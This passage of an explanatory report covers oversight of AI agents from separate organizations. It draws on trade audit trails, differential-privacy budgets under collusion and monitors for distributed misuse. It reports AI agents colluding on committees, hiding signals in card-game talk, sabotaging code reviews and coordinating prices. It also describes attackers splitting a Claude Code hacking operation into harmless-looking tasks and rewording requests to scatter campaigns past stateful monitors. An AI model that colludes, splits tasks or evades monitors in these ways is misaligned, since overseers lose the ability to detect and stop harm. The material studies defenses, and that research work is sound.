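| Consolidated audit trail | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and listed options, with a customer ID | Customers' names, futures, swaps |
| "Electronic blue sheets", which brokers supply on request | Completed trades, with the customer's name, address and tax number | Orders that did not lead to a trade |
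| Large-trader numbers | One number for each trader above a set volume, which the trader must give to all its brokers | Smaller traders |
| Swap data repositories | Swaps on shares, since November 2021 | Orders for the shares themselves |

The large-trader rule comes closest to the registries that some people propose for AI agents, because it requires traders to identify themselves. It applies to anyone who controls trades of at least two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, including trades in accounts they control through other people.

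The audit trail does not cover the trades that mattered most in either case. The program that regulators blamed for the flash crash sold futures, and Archegos used swaps. The audit trail would have shown the banks buying shares to hedge those swaps, but it would have recorded the purchases as the banks' own orders. An analyst might have noticed several banks buying shares in the same few companies without seeing that one client was behind the purchases.

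### Cost, privacy and the courts

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025 and, after some cuts, about $156 million for 2026. Costs exceeded the estimate partly because the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. A March 2026 order lets the operators delete data older than three years and relaxes their processing deadlines, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

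Privacy objections have changed what the database contains. The original plan would have collected customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of American individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to companies and foreign customers, and allowed the operators to delete the personal data already collected. Regulators now have to ask a broker who is behind a customer ID.

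The American Securities Association, a trade group, remained dissatisfied and called the system a "honeypot" of investor information that exposed people to government surveillance and foreign hackers. Randall (2026) reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* that in July 2026 the association cited an investigation of leaked SEC case files as proof of the danger. FINRA (2026) argued in June for keeping a consolidated record, which it considers essential to overseeing the markets.

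Opponents have also challenged the audit trail in court. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require it. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the order that set how the industry would pay for it. The SEC approved a revised funding model in March 2026, and opponents challenged it within days.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the expected savings at more than $100 million a year. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data they do now, but directly to the SEC or a contractor. The current system remains in place for now, as the public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026). If the SEC adopts the plan, Congress will decide each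 year how much to spend on the audit trail.

### Reading the record afterwards

With the audit trail, investigators can reconstruct a day's share trading without first collecting and matching every exchange's files. They can also add up one customer's orders across all brokers. No single bank could do either with Archegos's swaps, and the operators of two separate delegation trees can't do either now. A shared record for AI agents would need the same two kinds of link: one that follows a task from agent to agent and one that connects each agent to its principal.

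But the audit trail does not screen orders before they reach the exchange. The central database links the steps in each order's history afterwards. The operators originally had to provide those links the next day, but a 2025 SEC order relaxed that requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements* explains. The flash crash was over in less than an hour, so stopping such a fall requires a control that acts on orders as they arrive, such as an automatic halt in trading. A regulator could use the record to stop a position that builds up over months, as Archegos's did, but only if someone looks at the total and has the power to limit it.

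The record also can't always show who acted first. The SEC's November proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, two events up to 100 milliseconds apart can appear in the wrong order, and trading programs can respond to each other much faster than that.

Even a perfectly timed record doesn't contain the reasons for a trade. At Hwang's trial, a former Archegos trader who testified for the prosecution conceded that ViacomCBS's share price had once risen because of Oprah Winfrey's television interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Suppose two customers with different IDs both bought the stock the next morning. Their orders would look the same in the audit trail whether they had agreed to push up the price or had each decided to buy after watching the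 interview. Prosecutors could show what Hwang had intended largely because former Archegos employees testified. The judge called the testimony of the firm's former director of risk crucial to the conviction and did not sentence the witness to prison.

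## Privacy budgets given to separate analysts

The audit trail lets investigators add up a trader's orders after the fact. For sensitive data that is often too late, because nobody can take back an answer once an analyst has seen it. Privacy researchers have therefore developed ways to calculate in advance how much several analysts could learn by pooling their answers.

Suppose a hospital lets outside analysts ask how many of its patients have a rare disease. If the answer was 100 the day before a patient named Dana arrived and 101 the day after, an analyst can guess Dana's diagnosis. The hospital can prevent this with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that it would look almost the same with or without any one person's record. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used the technique successfully, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

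### Epsilon and the rule for adding losses

Write D and D′ for two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and M for the method that produces the noisy answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in O].

The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing Dana's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 2.72. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana is in the count can become at most 73% sure either way. Many systems also accept a tiny probability, called δ, that this guarantee fails. An analyst's privacy budget is the total ε that the custodian, here the hospital, lets that analyst use.

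*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) starts from the standard composition rule. If two answers have independent noise and privacy losses of ε₁ and ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the two likelihood ratios multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Suppose the hospital gives each of five analysts a budget of 1, and each uses all of it on the same count. The hospital adds Laplace noise, which at this budget has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. The true count is 100, and it would be 101 with Dana. Any answer below 100 is 2.72 times as likely without Dana as with her. One time in 32, all five answers fall below 100, and together they are 2.72⁵, or about 148, times as likely without her. Analysts who then share their answers can go from 50% to 99% sure that Dana is not in the count. Their total privacy loss is 5, although none of them exceeded a budget of 1. Per-tree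 limits also fail to cap the combined total.

### Sharing or dividing one budget

The hospital could instead set one budget of 1 for all five analysts together. This limits the total privacy loss no matter which analysts collude, but those who ask first may leave nothing for the rest. Zhang and He give the example of an outside researcher who uses up the budget before a company's own staff have asked anything.

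On the open web, an attacker could deliberately exhaust a shared privacy budget. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a draft web standard that lets browsers report, with noise, whether ads led to purchases. Each browser keeps a budget for every advertiser and can also keep one that all advertisers share. The attacker could register many domains and redirect a visitor through all of them, so that each domain uses its own allowance from the shared budget. In the paper's default settings, the shared budget is 8 and each domain's allowance is 1, so eight domains could exhaust the shared budget in one visit. Real advertisers would then get useless reports from that browser.

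The proposed remedy sets quotas on how much of the shared budget any one site can cause a browser to use, and lets each click or other user action bring in only two or three new sites. An attacker then needs many real user actions as well as many domains. On a month of real advertising data without an attack, well-chosen quotas left the median error at 5.2%, the same as with no quotas, while quotas that were too tight raised it to 14.0%. The draft standard has adopted the design.

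Tholoniat and colleagues also prove that separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. Suppose many analysts take a rough measurement and ask for details only if the result is high. Their shared budget then runs out sooner when the true figure is high. A newcomer whose query the system refuses can infer something about the figure without spending any of its own budget. The limit on the total still holds, but the newcomer has learned more than its own budget should allow. The researchers therefore guarantee only the limit on the total.

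The hospital could also divide the budget in advance, as Zhu and Wang's branches must when they lose contact. Each analyst would get 0.2, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 patients to 7.1. Any share that an analyst didn't use would be wasted.

### Noise that the analysts have in common

If five analysts ask the same question, the hospital could draw the noise once and give them all the same number. They would then learn nothing by comparing answers, and the total privacy loss would be 1 instead of 5.

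This also works for analysts with different budgets. *DProvDB* is a system that sits between a database and its analysts. It keeps a hidden noisy copy of each table of counts and makes noisier copies from it for the analysts. It uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. When independent Gaussian noises are added together, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances.

Suppose Alice's budget entitles her to an answer with a noise variance of 4, Bob's to a variance of 9 and Carol's to a variance of 25.

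1. The system looks up the true count, 100, and adds noise with a variance of 4. The noise happens to be 1.5, so the hidden copy reads 101.5.
2. Alice gets 101.5.
3. For Bob, the system adds fresh noise with a variance of 9 − 4 = 5 to the hidden copy. It draws −2.0, so Bob gets 99.5.
4. For Carol, it adds fresh noise with a variance of 25 − 4 = 21 to the hidden copy. It draws 4.2, so Carol gets 105.7.

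Each answer is as accurate as it would have been if nobody else had asked. If the three analysts pool their answers, the variance stays at 4, because Bob's and Carol's answers are Alice's plus random numbers that Alice could have generated herself. With independent noise, the best weighted average of the three answers would have had a variance of about 2.5. Zhang and He prove that the total privacy loss is the largest of the analysts' budgets rather than their sum, because the system consults the real data only once and no later calculation on a noisy answer can reveal more about the data.

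A smaller group can still learn more than its best-informed member knows. If Bob and Carol collude without Alice, they can average out some of the noise that the system added separately for each of them. This gives them a variance of about 8.0, slightly better than the 9 that Bob's budget allows, though they still can't do better than the hidden copy. In *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rule this out by requiring that no group's loss exceed the largest budget within that group. Their method makes each answer from the next most accurate one. Carol's answer would be Bob's plus noise with a variance of 16, so Bob would learn nothing new from it.

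Before *DProvDB*, Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015) pointed out in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* that the sum of two privacy losses is only an upper bound on the combined loss, and that releases with related noise can reveal much less than that sum suggests.

Analysts may also ask for a more accurate answer after a less accurate one has been released. In one of Zhang and He's examples, Alice has an answer at ε = 0.5 and Bob has one at 0.3, and then Bob asks for one at 0.7. The hidden copy is not accurate enough, so the system spends another 0.2 on a fresh noisy copy and averages the two, giving more weight to the more accurate one. The result is somewhat less accurate than a single release at 0.7 would be.

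Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Private Lossless Multiple Release*, avoid this loss of accuracy by using a different measure of privacy loss. For Gaussian noise, this measure is inversely proportional to the variance. To improve an answer from a variance of 4 to 2, the custodian draws a second answer with a variance of 4 and averages the two. The total privacy loss is exactly that of one answer with a variance of 2. Their method can release answers at any level of accuracy in any order.

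Sharing noise also lets the system answer more queries. In Zhang and He's tests with six analysts, *DProvDB* answered about two to four times as many as a version with independent noise and the same overall budget.

### What the bound depends on

The analysts must be asking about the same table. For different tables, the losses still add up.

| | Alice's loss | Bob's loss | Loss if they pool answers |
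|---|---|---|---|
| Table of ages | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Table of incomes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both tables | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Together, Alice and Bob reach a privacy loss of 1.1, which is less than the 1.6 they would reach with independent noise but more than either has alone. *DProvDB* therefore also enforces a limit on the whole database and refuses queries that would exceed it.

The custodian must also record what it has released, keep the hidden copy secret, and use a type of noise that it can add to later. Wang and colleagues show that Gaussian and Laplace noise both qualify. However, adding noise to a discrete Gaussian (a whole-number version of the bell curve) with a width of 1 cannot produce one with a width of 1.1.

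*Cookie Monster* (2024) describes the accounting method behind the draft advertising standard, in which a browser deducts from a privacy budget only when its user's data affect a report. If advertisers collude, the paper's theorem guarantees only that the privacy loss is at most twice the sum of their budgets. The limit drops to the sum itself if their queries never use one another's public data.

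The custodian can apply any of these bounds without knowing who is colluding, by assuming that everyone is. But that assumption uses up more of the budget. Zhang and He suggest that a custodian could sort analysts into groups that it believes will not share answers with one another, and give each group the full budget. If the hospital treated its own staff and outside researchers as two such groups, with a budget of 1 each, the total loss could reach 2 if the groups did share answers.

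### Agents that query the same service

The hospital can limit the total privacy loss because it answers every query and because there is a known rule for adding up the losses. Both would still be true if the analysts were AI agents from different delegation trees, whoever their principals were. Zhang and He also suggest, as future work, that when an analyst delegates access, the system could count the delegate's queries against that analyst's budget. Each delegation tree would then have its own limit within the limit on the database.

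Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, applies this accounting to a service that finds documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The service adds Gaussian noise to the scores used to choose documents and gives each account its own privacy budget.

Burnat shows that when k accounts with access to the same documents pool their results, their combined privacy loss grows roughly with √k, not k. Ten accounts with a budget of 1 each reach about 3.2, or at most 3.9 with a correction term that Burnat leaves out of the headline figure. Adding the budgets would give 10. The lower figures depend on accepting a small probability of failure, which also grows with the number of accounts.

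To limit the total, the provider has to assume a maximum number of colluding accounts. If it wants a total of about 1 and allows for ten colluding accounts, each account gets about 0.32. If twenty collude, the guarantee no longer applies. Burnat's bound also covers only the choice of documents. The language model then reads those documents and may quote them, which the noise does not prevent.

The actual leak may be much smaller than the bound. In a test on a million text passages, twenty colluding accounts tried to tell from the lists of retrieved documents alone whether a certain document was in the collection. Even with a very loose budget of 16 per account, they scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

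Some other limits on agents also have a natural custodian, such as a database that counts every agent's changes or the supplier in the example of the $800 rule. Each can enforce a shared cap without identifying which agents are working together, though one tree could use up the cap and shut out the others, as in the attack on the advertising budget. Shared noise has no equivalent for money or database changes, however. The hospital can give a second analyst the same answer without further loss of privacy, but orders of $450 and $400 always add up to $850.

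Noise also doesn't help much when an agent needs exact information. An agent that summarizes a confidential contract has to read the real text, and a privacy budget can't limit what it then tells an agent in another tree. In the pricing experiments, no custodian controlled the information that passed between the sellers. OpenAI's agents passed answers through a public wiki that OpenAI didn't run, so OpenAI could not have limited what they read there.

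Even privacy loss is hard to limit when two custodians hold records on the same person. Suppose an insurer also holds Dana's records, and the insurer and the hospital each allow a total loss of 1. An agent that queries both, or two agents that each query one and share the answers, can reach a loss of 2. The composition rule still gives the right total, but neither custodian can see how much loss the other has allowed, just as two gateways can't read each other's ledgers.

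## Detection that pools evidence across agents and accounts

A hospital can limit what analysts learn together because it can add up their privacy losses with a formula. No such formula exists for the harm in an ordinary request to an AI agent, so companies that offer AI models estimate that harm with a monitor, a separate program that reads the transcript of an agent's work and rates how suspicious it looks. Most monitors read one transcript at a time. If someone spreads a task over many accounts, each transcript may look harmless, and the company has to combine weak evidence from all of them.

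### What a monitor of single transcripts misses

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. A program outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic later uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

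Suppose a monitor scores requests from 0 to 1 and refuses any that reach 0.8. Ten accounts each send one part of a harmful task, and each part scores 0.4, so the monitor allows all ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop the task, but it would also block every honest request that scores 0.4 or higher, such as an administrator's question about scanning their own firm's network.

Splitting a task doesn't always hide it, because the parts may still contain suspicious material. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

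An existing detector scored 0.82–0.84 on tasks that were only split into pieces. When each piece also looked harmless by itself, the detector did no better than chance, even when it was given all the pieces joined into one text. A detector that analyzed how the pieces fit together scored 1.00.

Websites that limit traffic from each internet address can also miss activity spread across many addresses. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs the wiki incident from the site's own records and attributes about 1.7 million requests to the agents. The requests came from 8,719 addresses, and in the busiest hour each active address sent only 9.7 on average. None of the agents' requests is marked as blocked in the site's log, while 91,263 other requests from the same period are. This doesn't show that the agents spread their requests out on purpose.

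The simplest remedy is to pool everything one user does. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, asked experts to list the components of several kinds of harmful project. A model checks each session for these components, and the system records which ones each user has obtained. It raises an alarm when a user has enough of the components of any one project. This found 75.0% of the attacks in their test, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. But it works only for projects that the experts have listed, and a user could avoid the alarm by spreading the components across several accounts.

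### Combining evidence from many accounts

Brown and colleagues' monitor also links requests from different accounts. They call it "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier requests, and "online" because it works while new ones arrive. Each request goes through five steps:

1. **Scoring.** An ordinary monitor rates the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
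3. **Matching.** The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster of related requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Accumulation.** Each cluster keeps its most suspicious excerpts, without duplicates. The system adds up the highest scores.
5. **Escalation.** If the total passes a threshold, a second reader (also a language model) sees the new request beside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. A request also goes to the second reader if its own score is high but not high enough for refusal.

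Suppose the system escalates when a cluster's three highest scores add up to more than 1.2. Requests from three accounts score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50. Each is well below the 0.8 needed for refusal, but they add up to 1.35, so the second reader examines them together. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely for mentioning security flaws.

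Comparing each request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier transcript. About 99% of requests took roughly as long as they did with an ordinary monitor, and the delay mainly affected the few that needed the second reader.

Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one model divides a hacking exercise into ordinary-looking engineering jobs for agents under separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. The researchers then hid such attacks among harmless conversations and compared the two monitors. The table shows how many campaigns (complete attacks) each monitor caught.

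| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ordinary monitor caught more than half of the campaigns in this test, even though Brown and colleagues call such monitors "structurally blind" to distributed misuse. This may be partly because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so a task with many parts gives the monitor many chances to catch it.

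The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it detected campaigns after 25.4 harmful steps on a measure of the slowest detections, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. At that setting, it caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns.

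Early detection matters because a refusal can't undo steps the agents have already taken. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) credits a monitor only if its first alarm comes after the agent commits to something harmful and before it completes the overall goal. The paper tested 17 monitor set-ups on harmful tasks that a user had split up within one conversation. The better ones distinguished harmful from harmless conversations well, with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but all of them timed their alarms poorly. Timing is probably even harder when the parts of a task are in different accounts.

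According to Brown and colleagues, the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not clearly show this, since the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower level of traffic and 11 at the higher one. Both monitors catch a clearly smaller share of campaigns at the higher level, though partly because the limit on refusals is stricter there. A large provider's traffic would also contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

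Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that rewording requests could scatter a campaign across neighboring clusters and delay the second reader. Brown and colleagues therefore had the monitor match each request with several related clusters. The monitor also caught repeated attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because attackers reused variants of the same text under different accounts. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence and complete part of a task.

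### Probes and NARCBench

Some pricing agents stated their plans openly, but agents can also coordinate without writing anything suspicious. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of collusion in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from labeled examples. A probe usually multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 2 and −1, activations of 3 and 1 would give a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, though a real probe uses thousands of numbers. Training chooses weights that tend to give colluding agents higher scores than honest ones.

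*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. In the main tests, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the runs, some of the agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers score each agent with a probe and combine the scores, for example by taking the highest, or by subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

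On the committee task, all four models tested reached an AUROC of 1.00. The best method for each model did almost as well on a card game in which colluders hid signals in table talk. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, detected collusion in 11 of the 20 card games that involved it, even after seeing examples.

The results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review. The best method caught only 38% of collusion when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest runs. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on the game by Shi et al., in which two agents judge each other's work and nobody tells them to collude. The best of their five methods scored 0.728, and three did no better than guessing.

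### Instruction or decision

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) explains why instructed and uninstructed collusion might give such different results. Every colluder in NARCBench's committees had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do.

To test this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They then trained a better probe by including refusers among its honest examples, and another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join the collusion.

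| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Collusion attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The fall from 1.00 to 0.61 suggests that the probe had mostly detected the instruction, or the added sentence that told refusers they had declined. Removing the instruction also gave the probe an unfamiliar kind of text, which may explain part of the fall, but the probe trained on free choices kept more of its accuracy after the same change. In repeats with two other models and a code-review task, the first probe fell less far, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction therefore seems to provide most but not all of the signal.

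The other probe reached 0.73 without the instruction, so the agents' decisions do leave some trace. It is still a weak monitor, and it caught only 19% of attempts until Mohsin and Rahman trained it on more kinds of honest agents. Adding more examples of colluders did not help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private. Like the judge in the COLOSSEUM experiments, it may respond more to private agreement than to harm.

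Text monitors did not do better. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman show that scoring a run after the vote makes detection look easier than it is, because a rule that checks only whether anyone voted for the colluders' option scores 0.990.

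A probe that detects instructions could still help when an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input and the monitor can't see it. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the model, so no prompt mentioned it. The same probe ranked these agents almost perfectly (0.995), but at its old threshold it also flagged 21–28% of the honest runs. However, OpenAI's agents and most of the pricing agents started with neither a secret instruction nor a goal of colluding, so a probe of this kind might have found little in them to detect.

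### Finding a coalition of unknown size

Some of NARCBench's rules assume that exactly two agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman replace them with a scan statistic, a method that statisticians developed to find unusual clusters on a map. It considers every possible group of suspects and asks which one stands out most from the other agents. For a group C and the remaining agents R, the statistic is

S(C) = (average score in C − average score in R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|),

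where |C| and |R| are the numbers of agents in each. The denominator corrects for size, because the average of a small group varies more by chance.

Suppose five agents have probe scores of 4.0, 3.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. There are 30 possible groups of one to four suspects, but the strongest group of each size always consists of the agents with the highest scores, so only four groups need checking.

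| Suspects | Average of suspects | Average of the rest | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Top 2 | 3.80 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Top 3 | 2.70 | −0.05 | 3.0 |
| Top 4 | 2.10 | −0.40 | 2.2 |

The scan selects the top two agents. The monitor raises an alarm if 4.0 exceeds a threshold set using honest groups. For the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the July message board, the scan would check about 1,200 groups, far fewer than the 719,000 possible pairs.

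In the committee test, the scan identified the colluders almost exactly without being given their number. Mohsin and Rahman caution that it was mostly identifying the agents that had received the instruction. A live alarm based on the highest single score caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived. The scan also depends on each agent's individual score, so it will miss two agents that look ordinary separately and are suspicious only in combination.

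### A million honest sessions

The probe trained on free choices has an AUROC of 0.91 for whole committee runs, but most of its alarms would be false if collusion were rare. Suppose a provider runs it on a million honest sessions and 100 attempts at collusion. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 10,000 honest sessions and 45 of the attempts, so only about one alarm in 220 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

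The table applies the measured rates to the same imaginary traffic. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Brown and colleagues counted refused conversations and Mohsin and Rahman counted flagged committee runs.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Attempts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful monitor | 1.47% | 14,700 | 66 | 0.4% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 1% | 10,000 | 45 | 0.4% |
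| Probe trained on free choices, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 1,000 | 24 | 2.3% |

For half of the alarms to be real while the probe still caught 45 attempts, its false-alarm rate would have to be 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000 honest sessions. No test described here was large enough to measure a rate that low. Even Mohsin and Rahman's 0.1% threshold is based on only about four false alarms in 3,894 honest runs.

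A second check that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept every real one would cut the probe's 10,000 false alarms to 100, alongside 45 real alarms. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The stateful monitor's figures already include its second reader, and each of its false alarms is a refusal that an honest user would notice.

### Coordination or similar work

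Many honest accounts also behave alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied this problem on real chat logs. In model extraction, someone collects a model's answers through many accounts and uses them to train a cheaper copy. In 2026, Anthropic reported one such effort that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Khilar's detectors look for groups of accounts whose questions shift in the same direction in the same week. But questions from students with the same homework deadline also shift together, as do those from a company's automated scripts. The detectors can therefore detect a campaign only if it looks more unusual than any honest group active that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

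Because of the barrier, any detector that uses only the questions can catch the campaign with a probability of at most α/π, where π is the probability that an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign in a given week and α is the false-alarm rate that the provider accepts. If such an honest group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts 1% false alarms, the limit is 0.01/0.2 = 5%.

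When a campaign does differ from ordinary use, the provider can wait for evidence to accumulate, but the campaign continues in the meantime. Khilar shows that the best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D is the average amount of evidence per week. With α = 1% and D = 0.5, this is about nine weeks. A disguise that halves D doubles the wait to about 18 weeks.

On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the detectors, the most reliable one caught every simple campaign and 50–96% of those that mixed in ordinary text. It raised false alarms in about 2% of honest weeks or fewer. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost no campaigns in earlier tests. However, the campaigns' accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in these tests. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and well calibrated. The most reliable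 detector also flagged an honest group every time the group ran a public mathematics test through ten accounts.

Other evidence can help link accounts, much as trade investigators look for shared owners or funding. Khilar's method found 96–100% of a campaign's accounts when 30% were already known, but it used thresholds that a provider could not have set in advance.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of a shared operator among 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The signs included identical posts under different names, activity at the same times, and names that differed only by a number. About 13.7% of the agents showed at least one sign. In the largest case, the same command to create a digital token appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Even this might not prove a shared operator, since unrelated owners could have copied the command.

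A provider could also test a suspected group by slowing it down at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts, as Khilar suggests. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system 82–98% of the time. The test would take about three months and slow down honest users in the suspected group.

### What the methods need across trees

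The stateful monitor works only if one party receives the transcripts from every account. If trees A and B use the same provider's model, that provider can compare their transcripts even though their principals can't. If the trees use different providers, each provider has only half the evidence. Coverage can be incomplete even within one company, as it was when OpenAI left its hacking evaluations unmonitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers don't disclose how much of their internal agents' activity they monitor.

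Probes need access to the model's activations, which the company running a closed model has but its customers don't. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that checks a model's activations at every token for signs of hacking. When both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless traffic, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. The probe judges each agent separately, so a provider would still have to combine the scores to find a coalition.

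Providers could exchange probe scores without exchanging activations, but each model needs its own probe, and the scores would have to be comparable across models. Even for one model, a threshold that gave Mohsin and Rahman a 1% false-alarm rate gave 2.5% to 4.0% on a new task. Providers would also have to work out which agents on the open internet to scan together, whereas the researchers in the committee experiments already knew who belonged to each group.

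On the other hand, neither method needs the common objective that a measure of regret requires, so both are easier to apply to trees with different principals. But they can't show whether the coordination hurt anyone.

### Privacy

The main objection to pooling is that a provider would examine and connect millions of people's conversations to find a few coalitions. Ordinary monitors already read all the conversations they cover, so pooling mainly adds links between accounts and a longer memory. Those additions can still be harmful. Khilar warns that a statistic based on everyone's questions can leak information about them. With the stateful monitor, for example, one user's request could be refused partly because of what strangers had written, and an attacker might learn something about those strangers from the refusal.

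Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations and summarizes each group. For general research, the system removes personal details and drops groups that are too small. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, lists redaction, grouping, filtering and a final check by a language model among Clio's protections.

Anthropic switches some of these protections off for safety work because it has to identify the accounts involved. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Differential privacy would not help here because it would hide the accounts Anthropic needs to find.

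The available replies therefore concern who sees the results and what happens next. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorized staff and takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone. Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement. The stateful monitor offers less protection because it refuses requests automatically, so a person could review them only afterwards. Anthropic also leaves out certain trusted organizations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data, which protects their privacy but means that any agents they run are missing from the clusters.

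A provider can also store less. To decide whether to raise an alarm, Isak and Dressman's system needs only a list of components for each user, and the stateful monitor keeps only the most suspicious excerpts in each cluster. A provider could delete even these after a few days, but a slow campaign might then go unnoticed, because its early requests look harmless until the later ones arrive.

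## Proposals for agents that answer to different organizations

Finding a coalition doesn't help much if nobody has authority over all the agents in it. Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems of agents by how much governance any two interacting agents share. In the simplest setting, one organization runs all the agents. In another, several organizations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under rules they have all accepted. In an open environment, such as the public web, no central body sets the rules.

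A firm can move between these settings without noticing. If it builds an agent to deal with human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the firm's system now includes an agent that someone else governs.

| Setting | Main controls that bear on collusion | Problems still open |
|---|---|---|
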